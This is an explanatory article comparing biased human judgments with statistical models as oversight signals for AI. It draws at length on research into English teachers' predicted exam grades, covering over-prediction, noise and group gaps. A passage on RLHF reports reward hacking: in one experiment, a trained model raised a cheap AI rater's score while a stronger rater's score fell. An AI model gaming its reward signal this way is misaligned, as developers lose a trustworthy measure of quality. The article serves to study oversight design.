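# Choosing between biased human judgments and statistical models as oversight signals for AI

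## What is an oversight signal, and what can teachers tell us about it?

An oversight signal is a judgment of an AI system's output or behaviour that developers use to train, evaluate or monitor the system. The judgment can come from a person who reads two answers and picks the better one, from a statistical model (any fitted rule that turns recorded data into a prediction or a rating), or from a mixture of both. Both sources make mistakes. People tire, disagree and have favourites, while a model reproduces the patterns in its data, including the wrong ones. Anyone who builds or checks an AI system has to choose between them, and the choice is hard to base on evidence because, for much AI output, nobody ever finds out which judgment was right.

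Schools keep better records. Every year teachers in England forecast the exam grades of hundreds of thousands of pupils. The pupils then sit the exams, so researchers can compare each forecast with the result. They can also fit a model to the same pupils' earlier results and check whether it would have forecast better than the teachers did. The setting has nothing to do with AI, but the choice between human judgment and a statistical model is much the same.

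### How judgments train an AI system

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with loosely related fragments of web pages. Developers train it further so that it answers questions, and much of that training relies on judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first show the model good answers to many questions until it replies in that form.

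Then they collect labels. A label is one recorded judgment of one case. Typically the system writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater marks which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some teams also ask for ratings, where the rater scores a single answer from 1 to 5, but most teams train on the comparisons and keep only which answer won, not how strongly the rater preferred it. Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

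No team of people could read every answer that a system produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second language model, usually a copy of the first with a small extra output layer, that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual method of fitting, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, assumes that a rater's preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B):

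P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply that each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and scores of 2 for A and 1 for B imply a 73% chance for A. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these chances match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The system then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point, because training hard against an imperfect score tends to go wrong.

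The rater can also be a language model, called an AI rater or LLM judge, which receives instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented use of such labels in training at scale, had a model choose between two answers using principles from a written list. In a newer method, a person or, more often, another model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. The AI rater marks the criteria that an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met serves as the reward. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from an AI rater costs less than a cent, so most developers will try an AI rater before hiring people.

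The kinds of judgment used to train a system can also be used to check it. Raters can compare answers from two versions before a release, or flag bad outputs from a system already in use.

### Noise and bias

Scoring a judgment means comparing it with a criterion, which is a later or better measurement such as an exam result or an answer that an expert has checked. The error is the judgment minus the criterion. Errors are noise if they vary from case to case without a consistent direction, and systematic bias if they tend in the same direction across many cases or across the cases of one group.

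A standard identity splits the total between them: mean squared error = bias² + variance. Bias here is the average error, and variance is the average squared distance of the individual errors from that average. Suppose a teacher predicts grades for four pupils and comes out 2, 1, 1 and 0 grades too high:

- Bias: (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1, and 1² = 1
- Variance: (1² + 0² + 0² + (−1)²) / 4 = 0.5
- Mean squared error: (2² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / 4 = 1.5, which is 1 + 0.5

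The error in real predictions splits in a similar way. *Student Sociodemographic and School Type Differences in Teacher-Predicted vs. Achieved Grades* (Leckie and Maragkou, 2023) compared 465,723 predicted grades with the grades the pupils went on to get. The predictions were on average 0.84 of a grade too high, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.05, so the mean squared error was 0.71 + 1.10 = 1.81. Roughly two-fifths of the squared error therefore comes from a system-wide tendency to predict too high, and the rest comes from variation around that average.

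Bias and noise need different remedies. Averaging the judgments of several raters reduces the noise if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't reduce a bias they share. With the error pattern above and independent noise, the average of four teachers' predictions would have a mean squared error of 1.125. A hundred teachers would bring it down to 1.005, and no number of them would bring it below 1. In practice averaging would help less than that, because some of the scatter comes from the pupil's luck on the day of the exam, which no teacher can foresee. Measuring bias requires a criterion, but once it has been measured, it is easy to correct. If every prediction is one grade too high, subtracting one grade from each removes the bias.

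Lambert gives a practitioner's rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and labels from AI raters are the reverse. If that holds, collecting more human labels steadily improves the signal, while more labels from the same AI rater mostly repeat the same mistakes. But the teachers fit the rule badly, because their forecasts contain a good deal of both noise and bias. Lambert also lists several biases among the known problems in human preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

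### Predicted grades in England

A-levels are single-subject exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 18, at the end of school. University applicants most often take three. The grades are A*, A, B, C, D, E and U (unclassified, a fail). Researchers commonly convert these to numbers, from 6 for an A* to 0 for a U, so an error of "one grade" means one step on this scale. JCQ (2026), the body that represents the exam boards, counted 349,917 A-level students in the summer of 2026. Of the grades awarded, 9.6% were A*, 28.5% were A or A*, and 97.5% were E or better.

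Pupils apply to university before they sit these exams, through a central service called the Universities and Colleges Admissions Service (UCAS). Each applicant can name up to five courses. For courses that start in 2027, UCAS's *Dates and deadlines for uni applications* gives a deadline of 15 October 2026 for Oxford, Cambridge and most courses in medicine, dentistry and veterinary science, and 13 January 2027 for most others. The exams come about six months after a typical application, so the form includes teachers' predicted grades for every subject instead of results.

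Universities read the predictions along with the pupil's grades from the GCSE exams taken at 16, a personal statement and a school reference. They then make offers, usually on condition that the pupil reaches certain grades. The pupil picks one offer as a "firm" choice and another, generally with lower requirements, as "insurance". Pupils then sit their exams and get the results in August. They go to their firm choice if they meet its conditions and fall back on their insurance place if they don't. Critics have long called for applications to wait until the results are out. The government consulted on the idea after the pandemic and kept the existing system, according to *Grade expectations* (2022).

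UCAS's *Predicted grades*, its guidance for schools, defines a predicted grade as the grade a school believes the applicant is likely to achieve "in positive circumstances". The guidance calls for evidence, such as past performance, internal tests and current work, but also states that an aspirational prediction can motivate a pupil. Some of the overprediction in the figures above is therefore deliberate. Human raters of AI output also work under instructions, so what looks like bias may sometimes come from following them.

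The comparison that runs through the following sections pairs the two settings like this:

| | Schools | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The case | One pupil in one subject | One output, or a pair of outputs |
| Human judge | Teacher | Human rater |
| Statistical judge | Model built on past exam results | AI rater |
| Criterion | Exam result | Ground truth, such as a verified answer |
| What hangs on the judgment | University offers | Training, evaluation and monitoring |

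The model in the schools column can be quite simple. *Grade expectations* describes one that forecasts each of a pupil's A-level grades from their GCSE grades across 57 possible subjects, without using information about anything the pupil has done since.

### Where the comparison is weak

Almost every pupil gets exam results, which can be used to check teachers' predictions. Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator for England, describes grades as the product of pupils' performance in exams marked by the exam boards, so teachers do not determine the results themselves. The check is still imperfect. Leckie and Maragkou point out that an optimistic prediction may itself raise a pupil's grade, which would make the measured error smaller than the true one.

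AI developers have an equivalent for only some tasks. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems get their feedback, lists creative writing, open-ended questions and long, multi-step tasks among those where several outcomes may be valid and no exact check exists. Human checking grows more expensive as outputs get longer. Once tasks approach the limits of expert ability, checkers may need a model's help to find errors, and the criterion is then no longer independent of what is being tested. Without a criterion, developers cannot calculate the bias term. They can still measure how often raters agree, but that measure detects noise and not any bias the raters share.

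Teachers also forecast a future result, so part of their error comes from what happens between their prediction and the exam months later, whereas a rater judges a finished text. Teachers' error rates are therefore a poor guide to the size of raters' errors, even where the kinds of error match. And a preference label may not be a forecast of anything. As Lambert notes, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown, and where the question is one of taste, the rater's preference is about the closest thing to a criterion available.

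Teachers also know far more than raters of AI output do about the case they are judging. They have seen a pupil's recent tests and practice exams, know whether the work has been getting better or worse, and may know about an illness or trouble at home. *Grade expectations* identifies this knowledge as what a model of past results lacks. A rater of AI output usually sees only a prompt and a couple of answers. Raters who know nothing of the author are spared the pressure that teachers can face from pupils and parents, but with little else to go on, they may rely on visible features such as length and layout. More importantly for the choice between human and machine, an AI rater can read exactly the same text as a human rater, so human raters mostly lack any advantage that teachers get from private knowledge.

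The biggest difference between pupils and AI models is how strongly they adapt to whoever grades them. A pupil may learn what a teacher likes, but hands in one essay at a time. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, with a cheap AI rater supplying the reward. At each of 600 steps, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI rater, about twenty times as expensive, also graded the model's answers to a separate set of test questions. Both raters' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger rater's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training rater's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions the fall was steeper, at 22 points from the peak. The stronger rater can be wrong too, but a constant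 bias in either rater would only shift its scores up or down, so it could not explain why one rater's scores fell while the other's rose. The same pattern has appeared with reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality widens predictably as training optimises harder for that score.

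This changes which errors matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a score that equals true quality plus a constant. Such a score ranks every output correctly, so choosing the top scorer from any number of candidates does no harm. In English admissions a constant error hurts pupils, because offers depend on predicted grades. UCAS finds in its modelling that the further pupils fall below their predictions, the less likely they are to get a place on the course they chose. For an AI system in training, the dangerous errors are those tied to something the system can produce more of. A rater whose errors average zero on ordinary answers can still make a bad training target if some rare kind of answer fools the rater, because training will make that kind of answer common.

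## How accurate are teachers' predictions, and when are they too high?

Teachers' predictions can be accurate about the order of pupils or about the grades they get, and researchers measure the two separately. They mostly measure order with the correlation between teachers' judgments and pupils' scores, which is 1 when the two line up perfectly and about 0 when the judgments are no guide to the scores. To measure accuracy about grades, they count how many predictions match the results, or average the errors. A teacher who predicts every pupil exactly one grade too high gets every grade wrong but the order right. Adding a grade to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation does not rule out over-prediction.

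Raters who pick the better of two AI answers only have to rank them correctly, but someone deciding whether an output is good enough to release also has to judge how good it is.

### How well teachers rank pupils

Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, pooled 122 studies in which teachers judged the attainment of 85,878 pupils, mostly in language and mathematics. The studies compared these judgments with another measure, typically a standardised test. The average correlation, with larger studies counting for more, was .58. Random error in either measure pulls such a figure towards zero: a pupil may have a bad day, and a teacher may rate the same pupil differently a week later. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. Where studies reported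 reliabilities, they averaged .89 for the teachers' judgments and .86 for the tests:

.58 / √(.89 × .86) ≈ .66

Kaufmann's fuller calculation gives .65.

Earlier reviews found similar correlations. Hoge and Coladarci found a mean of .65 across 16 studies in 1989, and Südkamp and colleagues found a mean of .63 and a median of .53 across 75 later studies in 2012. When Kaufmann weighted the same studies by number of pupils, the averages were .66 and .56. Another 26 studies, published between 2009 and 2018, averaged .59. Teachers ranked pupils about equally well in mathematics and in language.

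If teachers' judgments and pupils' scores both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of .58 means that a teacher puts two randomly chosen pupils in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At .65, the figure is about 73%. Teachers' judgments therefore contain real information about the order of pupils, but a single comparison between two pupils is often wrong.

Results also vary considerably between studies. Kaufmann estimates that the corrected correlation lies between .48 and .81 in 80% of studies. Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers judge more accurately when they know which test their judgments will be checked against and when they are asked a specific question. Anyone who writes instructions for raters can arrange both conditions.

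A-level teachers, who know the syllabus and have usually marked a practice exam, seem to do better than the average. *Predictive validity of A-level grades and teacher-predicted grades* (McManus, Woolf and colleagues, 2021) lists three studies in which teachers ranked candidates for the exam boards, with correlations of .78, .66 and about .82. *An investigation of A level teachers' methods when estimating student grades* (Child and Wilson, 2015) collected predictions from 14 teachers of chemistry and English literature for 239 pupils who sat their exams that summer. For 12 of the 14 teachers, the correlation between predicted and actual rank order was between .77 and .94. The same teachers got only 56% of the grades exactly right, and nearly twice as many predictions were too high as too low. They were a small group of volunteers, but their results show that teachers can rank pupils well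 and still misjudge their grades.

### How far the grades are out

The best-known figures on how often predictions are too high or too low come from Wyness (2016), *Predicted grades: accuracy and impact*, which covers about 859,000 people who applied to UK universities between 2013 and 2015. Wyness converted each applicant's best three A-levels to points and compared the predicted total with the achieved one. The totals matched for 16% of applicants, while the prediction was too high for 75% and too low for 8.5%. Most misses were modest, with 45% of all applicants one or two grades below their predicted total, but 6% were five grades below, the difference between AAA and BCC. On average, predictions were about 1.7 grades too high in total across the three subjects. Murphy and Wyness reported the same figures in a later paper.

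The 16% accuracy is for applicants' totals over three subjects. Readers often confuse it with the accuracy for single grades, which is much higher. McManus and colleagues compared 237,030 A-level predictions for medical school applicants between 2010 and 2018 with the grades achieved. Of these predictions, 48.8% were exactly right, 44.7% were too high and 6.5% were too low. Totals are right less often because all three predictions must be right or their errors must cancel. If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of being right, all three would be right for one applicant in eight.

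On the best-three measure, predictions have since moved further from results. Among 106,940 English 18-year-olds who applied in 2019, UCAS found that results averaged 2.45 grades below predictions across three A-levels, and 79.9% of applicants missed their prediction. That is about 0.82 of a grade per subject, close to the 0.84 that Leckie and Maragkou found. In 2023, 17% of the applicants in UCAS's *A fixed effects approach to investigating firm choice acceptance* reached or beat their predicted total, and 21% fell five or more grades short of it. These groups differ somewhat from Wyness's, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But UCAS also reports that the gap widened over a decade, excluding the years of pandemic grading, and then narrowed slightly in 2024. For 2025, UCAS reports that schools predicted AAA or better for around half of UK 18-year-olds, while 26% of accepted applicants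 achieved it.

Part of the change may come from the loss of AS-level grades as evidence. Pupils in England used to sit AS-levels, exams halfway through the course that counted towards the final grade. All but one of the 16 teachers who described their methods to Child and Wilson used the AS grade in the subject when predicting. After the exam reforms of the mid-2010s, the AS no longer counted towards the final grade, and many schools dropped it. In Wales and Northern Ireland, where AS-levels remain part of the A-level, fewer applicants miss their predictions by four grades or more, according to UCAS. Predictions are also more accurate for vocational qualifications with regular assessment during the course.

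GCSE predictions are much closer to results on average. FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, collected about a million predictions from 740 schools in May and June and compared them with the August results of the 140,000 pupils. GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1. In almost every subject the average prediction was within a quarter of a grade of the average result, and the largest gap, in computer science, was 0.4. Teachers predicted a grade 4 or better for 78% of entries, and 74% achieved it. But they predicted a 9 for only 4.3% of entries, and 5.2% achieved it.

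In all but four subjects, fewer than half of the predictions for individual pupils matched the result. English literature and mathematics both had almost no average error, but only 34% of predictions were exactly right in English literature, compared with more than half in mathematics. Some of this difference probably comes from the exams, because two examiners are more likely to agree on a mathematics script than on an essay. A teacher can correctly predict that a pupil will produce work worth a 4, and the examiner may still give it a 3 or a 5. Overall, the GCSE predictions had little bias but a lot of noise, which the averages alone don't show.

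### Why A-level predictions are too high

Part of the optimism follows UCAS's guidance. The version that McManus and colleagues consulted in April 2020 asked for predictions that were "aspirational but achievable", which encouraged optimism more openly than today's version does. In a UCAS survey of 565 teachers and advisers in England at the end of the 2018 application cycle, 41% considered their own school's predictions "stretching" or "highly aspirational", and nearly three-quarters called the entry requirements of the pupil's first-choice course important when predicting. Using those requirements is hard to defend as forecasting, because they have no obvious bearing on how well the pupil knows the subject. UCAS now tells schools to set predictions independently of an applicant's choices.

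Optimistic predictions can also help pupils. A higher prediction can win an offer from a more selective course, and pupils who miss it by a little often still get in. Among the 2023 applicants whom UCAS studied, 88% of those who fell one grade short across three A-levels got into their first choice, as did 74% of those two grades short and 57% of those three short. But only 19% of those five or more grades short did. The rates for all applicants would be somewhat higher, because the analysis left out courses that accepted everyone. Wyness points out that teachers have little reason to predict low, since a low prediction may discourage the pupil and makes an offer less likely. The teachers in Child and Wilson's study said they often predicted high on purpose, to motivate pupils and because pupils compete for places. One school took the grade forecast by a statistical service and raised it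 by one.

An incentive like this changes what a prediction means. Suppose a teacher knows a pupil's true chances of getting each grade, but thinks that predicting too low does four times as much harm, grade for grade, as predicting too high. Let u be the harm per grade of predicting too low and o the harm per grade of predicting too high. The prediction with the least expected harm is then the point that the result has this chance of falling below:

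u / (u + o) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

If possible results follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1.05 grades from Leckie and Maragkou's data, the 80% point lies 0.88 of a grade above the middle, close to the 0.84 of a grade of optimism they measured. So a teacher with no false beliefs could produce predictions about as optimistic as the real ones. This is only an illustration, because the measured spread also includes differences between teachers. But it suggests that training teachers to forecast better may do little about over-prediction, while asking them separately for the most likely grade, on a form that no university sees, might do more. It also suggests a second way losing AS-levels could have raised predictions. With less evidence, the spread of possible results is wider, which raises the 80% point even if no teacher has become more generous.

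Incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Until 2015 teachers also sent forecasts to the exam boards in May, months after the university applications had gone in. Three sets of these forecasts that Child and Wilson summarise, for exams between 2009 and 2014, contained about three grades that were too high for every one that was too low. In the university predictions for medical applicants the ratio was about seven to one. McManus and colleagues conclude that over-prediction seems to be a feature of all predictions by teachers, even where there is nothing to gain. That goes a little too far. The boards could use the forecasts as evidence in appeals, so teachers had some reason to be generous, and the GCSE predictions show that the average error can be close to zero. (FFT's figures may flatter teachers, since some schools might have collected the predictions after the exams.)

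Teachers can also misjudge the level without any motive to do so. At around age 12, Dutch pupils receive a recommendation from their primary school that largely determines which type of secondary school they can enter. *Teacher's Pet* (Coveney, 2026) shows that these recommendations depend on a pupil's rank in the class as well as on the pupil's attainment. It uses data on around 460,000 pupils and compares pupils with the same test scores whose classmates happened to be stronger or weaker. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Small differences in classroom ranking can shape secondary school advice*, a rise of ten percentiles in class rank, or about three places, adds roughly 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a recommendation for the top track. A low rank makes the lowest recommendation more likely.

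The effect remained after Coveney controlled for work ethic, self-confidence and behaviour, and appeared again in a separate survey of 48,000 pupils. The most experienced teachers relied on rank even more when deciding which pupils were weak. Coveney suggests that teachers find it hard to judge a child's absolute ability, so they instead compare children in the same room, which is easier. A rater of AI output could make the same mistake by giving a mediocre answer a high score because it followed several bad ones, though the Dutch data don't measure how often that happens.

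### Correcting the level while keeping the order

Subtracting a measured bias from every prediction doesn't change the noise or the ranking of the pupils. Taking 0.84 of a grade off each of the predictions that Leckie and Maragkou studied would cut the mean squared error by 39%, from 1.81 to 1.10. The root mean squared error, which is measured in grades, would fall by a smaller proportion, from 1.35 to 1.05.

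Subtracting a constant works less well on real grades because the scale has a top. An A* counts as 6, and subtracting 0.84 leaves 5.16, which rounds to an A. Nobody would then be forecast an A*, although 23.7% of the grades that McManus and colleagues' medical applicants achieved were A*s. The average error also depends on the grade predicted, because a predicted A* can be too high but never too low, while a predicted B can be wrong in either direction. A single constant is therefore only an approximation.

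It is also easy to measure this dependence the wrong way round. Wyness grouped applicants by their results and found that those who achieved EEE had been predicted CCD on average, while only those with A*A*A or better tended to beat their predictions. This looks as if teachers inflate the weakest pupils' grades most. But grouping by result would produce some of that pattern even with unbiased predictions, because the pupils with the worst results include many who had a bad day. Someone who wants to correct a prediction knows the prediction and not the result, so the useful grouping is by predicted grade. Child and Wilson's 239 predictions give these averages:

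| Predicted grade | Pupils | Average result | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* (6) | 44 | 5.39 | −0.61 |
| A (5) | 75 | 4.79 | −0.21 |
| B (4) | 56 | 4.02 | +0.02 |
| C (3) | 42 | 3.02 | +0.02 |
| D (2) | 13 | 2.08 | +0.08 |
| E (1) | 9 | 1.22 | +0.22 |

Predictions in this group were too high by an average of only 0.16 of a grade. Subtracting 0.16 from every prediction would take off too little at the top and would make good predictions worse from B downwards. Replacing each predicted grade with the average result of pupils predicted that grade works better, and it keeps the order because the averages fall steadily from A* to E. The bottom rows cover very few pupils, so their exact values mean little.

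Schools also differ in how optimistic their predictions are. After allowing for pupils' earlier results, background and type of school, UCAS found a difference of 0.71 of a grade, over three A-levels, between a fairly cautious school (the 20th percentile) and a fairly optimistic one (the 80th). A single national correction would penalise the cautious school and leave the optimistic one with an advantage. Correcting each school by its own record would be fairer, but small schools have few past pupils to base a correction on. Teachers who knew that universities would deduct a grade could also raise their predictions by a grade to compensate.

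The teachers' record suggests relying more on human raters' rankings of AI outputs than on their raw scores. When the same rater compares two answers, any constant leniency cancels out. If a developer needs to know how good an output is, and not just how it ranks, experts can check a sample of outputs. The developer can then replace each score with the average quality the experts found at that score, as in the table. The sample has to cover each rater, or at least each group of raters who share instructions, for the same reason that a national correction does not work for individual schools.

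Rankings from different raters cannot be combined directly. If one pupil is third in her class and another is fifth in his, we still don't know which of them is stronger, and the same difficulty arises when raters see different sets of answers. Leniency also hides the order within a single rater's scores when too many of them bunch at the top of the scale. One of Child and Wilson's English teachers predicted an A for eight pupils and an A* for the ninth. Five of the nine got an A*, and two got a B. This teacher's rank correlation was .47, the lowest of the 14. Similarly, if a rater gives nearly every answer five out of five, subtracting the rater's leniency afterwards cannot recover which answers were better.

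### Whether the exam is the right criterion

All these figures are calculated as if the exam result were the truth. But an exam captures a few hours' work, while a teacher has watched the pupil for a year or more, so the teacher may be right when the two disagree. One way to test this is to compare how well the teacher's prediction and the exam result each forecast a later outcome.

McManus and colleagues compared how well predicted and attained A-level grades forecast the later performance of about 12,600 UK medical students who had applied between 2010 and 2014. The main outcome was the score that each medical school gives its students for their first four years, expressed in tenths of the year group. Attained grades correlated .297 with this score and predicted grades .198, so the exam results accounted for about 9% of the variation and the predictions for about 4%. In the first part of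 the exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, taken seven or eight years after the application, the correlations were .421 for attained grades and .283 for predicted grades. Adding the predictions to the exam results barely improved the forecast. Adding GCSE grades and admissions tests to the predictions raised their correlation with the medical school score to only .231, well below the .297 for exam results alone.

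All of these correlations are low partly because medical schools admit only strong applicants, whose grades vary little. Selection depends more on attained grades than on predicted ones, so it lowers the correlation for attained grades more. After correcting for selection and for unreliability, McManus and colleagues put the correlations with the medical school score at .403 for attained grades and .251 for predicted grades. In their model, selecting on predicted grades would make outcomes noticeably but not drastically worse. The share of students who finish in the lowest tenth would rise from 7.2% to 8.1%, and the share in the top tenth would fall from 10.1% to 8.8%.

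The comparison is not entirely fair to the teachers. They had to predict by mid-October, more than half a year before the exams, so the exam results also reflect learning that had not yet happened. Optimism also made the predictions less informative, because schools predicted an A* for 39.3% of these applicants' grades, and pupils whose predictions are all A*s cannot be told apart. An exam that awards fewer A*s separates them better. The later outcomes were also largely exams, which reward the same skills as A-levels. McManus and colleagues accept that predictions might do better against measures of communication or caring, which they did not have.

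Within those limits, the result supports using exam grades to score teachers' predictions, though the grades are not exact. McManus and colleagues estimated the reliability of an applicant's best three A-level grades at .827, so some of the apparent error in teachers' predictions is error in the exam grades. But random error explains only part of the disagreement. The correlation between predicted and attained totals in this group was .585, and correcting for random error in both raises it to .73. If predictions and exams measured the same thing and differed only by random error, the corrected correlation would be close to 1.

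## Do teachers' predictions favour some groups of pupils?

Teachers' A-level predictions are 0.84 of a grade too high on average, but they could be inflated much more for some pupils than for others. That might do more harm than the average error, which would give no applicant an advantage over another if it were the same for everyone. Universities compare applicants, so a group whose predictions are inflated more can win offers that would otherwise have gone to others.

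Researchers look for such favouritism in three main ways. They can compare predictions with exam results and check whether the errors differ between groups. This covers whole year groups and real decisions, but pupils keep learning between the prediction and the exam. Researchers can also compare the marks teachers give their own pupils with the same pupils' marks on a blind test, whose marker doesn't know who the pupil is. The two marks can date from the same few weeks, though the teacher's mark may cover things the test leaves out, such as spoken English. Finally, researchers can ask teachers to mark identical work under different names. If the names are assigned at random, only the name can explain a consistent difference in marks. But the teachers are marking a few short answers by strangers, and they may treat pupils they know differently.

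### Over-prediction by group

Leckie and Maragkou studied 465,723 predictions for 170,750 pupils at 2,490 schools in England who applied to university in 2018/19, the last application round before the pandemic. Teachers predicted 60.7% of the grades too high, 31.8% exactly right and 7.5% too low. Nearly a quarter of the predictions were too high by two grades or more.

On raw averages, teachers' predictions appear to favour disadvantaged pupils. Predictions were 1.01 grades too high for pupils from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and 0.72 too high for those from the least deprived fifth. They were 1.07 grades too high for Black pupils, 1.00 for Asian pupils and 0.77 for white pupils. Fee-paying independent schools had the lowest over-prediction of any school type, at 0.72 grades.

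Part of this pattern comes from the top of the grade scale. Suppose that teachers at two schools all follow the same rule and predict one grade above the result each pupil will get, and that each school has four pupils:

| | Results | Predictions | Average over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School X | A*, A*, A, B | A*, A*, A*, A | 0.5 |
| School Y | A, B, C, D | A*, A, B, C | 1.0 |

School X's teachers cannot predict anything higher than A*, and this is the only reason School Y's teachers look twice as generous. For the same reason, any group with better results will tend to show less over-prediction.

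Comparing only pupils who got the same result would remove the difference in this example. But a prediction may itself affect the result, so Leckie and Maragkou compared pupils with similar GCSE scores, which pupils already have when teachers predict. They then added further controls in steps. A positive gap in this table means that teachers over-predicted more for the group named first:

| Comparison | Raw gap (grades) | Adjusted gap | Held constant |
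|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.01 | 0.15 | GCSE scores, subject |
| Most and least deprived areas | 0.29 | 0.17 | GCSE scores, subject, courses applied for |
| Oxford or Cambridge applicants and others | −0.24 | 0.05 | GCSE scores |
| Independent schools and the average for all pupils | −0.12 | 0.06 | All of these, pupils' backgrounds, county and single-sex schooling |

After every control, the gaps in favour of pupils from deprived areas, and of Black and Asian pupils over white pupils, shrink but don't disappear. The gaps for independent schools and for applicants to Oxford and Cambridge reverse. Teachers therefore seem somewhat more generous to poorer pupils than to similar richer ones, and more generous to pupils at independent schools than to similar pupils elsewhere. The raw figures hid the gender gap because girls have higher GCSE scores and take more arts subjects, both of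 which are associated with less over-prediction.

Leckie and Maragkou suggest that ambitious pupils and their parents may press teachers for higher predictions. Sixth-form colleges, which teach only pupils over 16, still make cautious predictions after the controls are added. These colleges average 270 applicants, compared with 68 for all schools, so they may check predictions more centrally and face less personal pressure. Predictions also vary by county. Adding the controls narrows the gap between the most and least optimistic of 47 counties only from 0.50 to 0.40 of a grade, which suggests that local habits vary for reasons that have little to do with the pupils.

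Correcting for such gaps could create legal problems. A university that knew about the gender gap could prefer a boy to a girl with the same predicted grades, because he is more likely to achieve them. Leckie and Maragkou point out that this might count as sex discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though it would be meant to undo an unfair difference in the predictions.

### Teachers' marks and blind marks

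Teachers in England used to assess 11-year-olds at about the time the same pupils sat national tests. Burgess and Greaves compared the two sets of results for 2002 to 2005, with more than two million observations. In *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, a review of 22 such comparisons for Ofqual, Lee and Newton use some of their figures to show how much a gap can depend on the controls. In English, Indian pupils were 2.1 percentage points more likely than white pupils to get a lower level from the teacher than from the test. Among pupils with the same test level, the gap was 1.7 points. It fell to about zero after controls for special needs, first language, free school meals, gender and one other characteristic. Within the same school, Indian pupils were 1.8 points less likely than white pupils to get the lower level. The result changed because Indian pupils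 more often attended schools whose teachers marked everyone low.

Most of the other gaps Burgess and Greaves found changed little in that last step. In English, mathematics and science, teachers gave Black Caribbean and Black African pupils lower assessments than white pupils with the same test results. Across the 22 studies, teachers' marks often favoured girls slightly, and usually favoured better-off pupils and those without special educational needs. For ethnicity, Lee and Newton found gaps in both directions, and no gap in some studies.

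Some of these tests are poor checks on bias. Swedish teachers could mark their own pupils' national tests, and Danish examiners could see the names of pupils and schools. If test markers share the teachers' bias, comparing test results with teachers' assessments won't reveal it. English teachers could see the test results before they settled their own assessments, which probably made the two agree more closely. In 2008, Lavy used a cleaner comparison from Israel, where pupils sat a school exam that their own teachers marked and a state exam that outsiders set and marked. Girls did better on the school exam than boys with the same state result, in both mathematics and English. Lavy and Sand later used the same kind of comparison to study gender bias.

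Even a clear gap between groups may have little to do with the group itself. In American data, Cornwell and colleagues found that teachers rated girls higher than boys with the same test scores. The gap more or less vanished when the researchers accounted for how earlier teachers had rated each child's classroom behaviour. If a mark is meant to measure reading, rewarding good behaviour is still an error, and it still disadvantages boys on average. But warning teachers about sexism would not fix it, because they would also be marking down badly behaved girls.

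### How noise can look like bias

Comparing teachers' ratings of pupils with the same test score treats that score as the pupils' true level. Because test scores are noisy, this comparison can show a gap in ratings between groups even when the noise affects every group equally. Suppose that a richer and a poorer pupil get the same score, and that richer pupils do better on average. The richer pupil is then more likely to have scored below their true level, and the poorer pupil above theirs. A teacher who has seen both at work all year will tend to rate the richer pupil higher, and will usually be right.

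van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, work out how large this false gap is:

measured gap = true gap + γ × δ × (1 − λ)

Here γ is how strongly teachers' judgments depend on ability, δ is how much ability differs between the groups, and λ is the test's reliability among pupils of the same background. The false part disappears only if the test is perfectly reliable, the groups are equally able, or teachers ignore ability.

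The study applied the formula to 148,019 Dutch pupils whose teachers recommended a type of secondary school at age 12. Among pupils with the same test score, one standard deviation more in parental income, about €38,000 a year, was associated with a 2.8-percentage-point higher chance of a recommendation for one of the two tracks that lead to higher education. The test's reliability was about 0.88, so the part of this gap due to noise in the test was 0.433 × 0.229 × 0.12 = 0.012, or 1.2 points, which leaves a true gap of 1.6 points. Across three methods of correction, noise accounted for 35% to 43% of the measured gap, although the test was reliable by the usual standards.

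The same problem helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the English data. In *Tracing the Origins of Gender Bias in Teacher Grading*, Maragkou analysed 722,353 predictions in ten subjects between 2017 and 2019. Among pupils who went on to get the same A-level grade, Black pupils and those from poorer families had received lower predictions in most subjects, which seems to conflict with Leckie and Maragkou's findings. But when Maragkou used tests from age 11 to correct for noise in the A-level results, these gaps often reversed. Murphy and Wyness's finding that high-achieving poorer pupils get lower predictions may have the same cause, since they also grouped pupils by their results.

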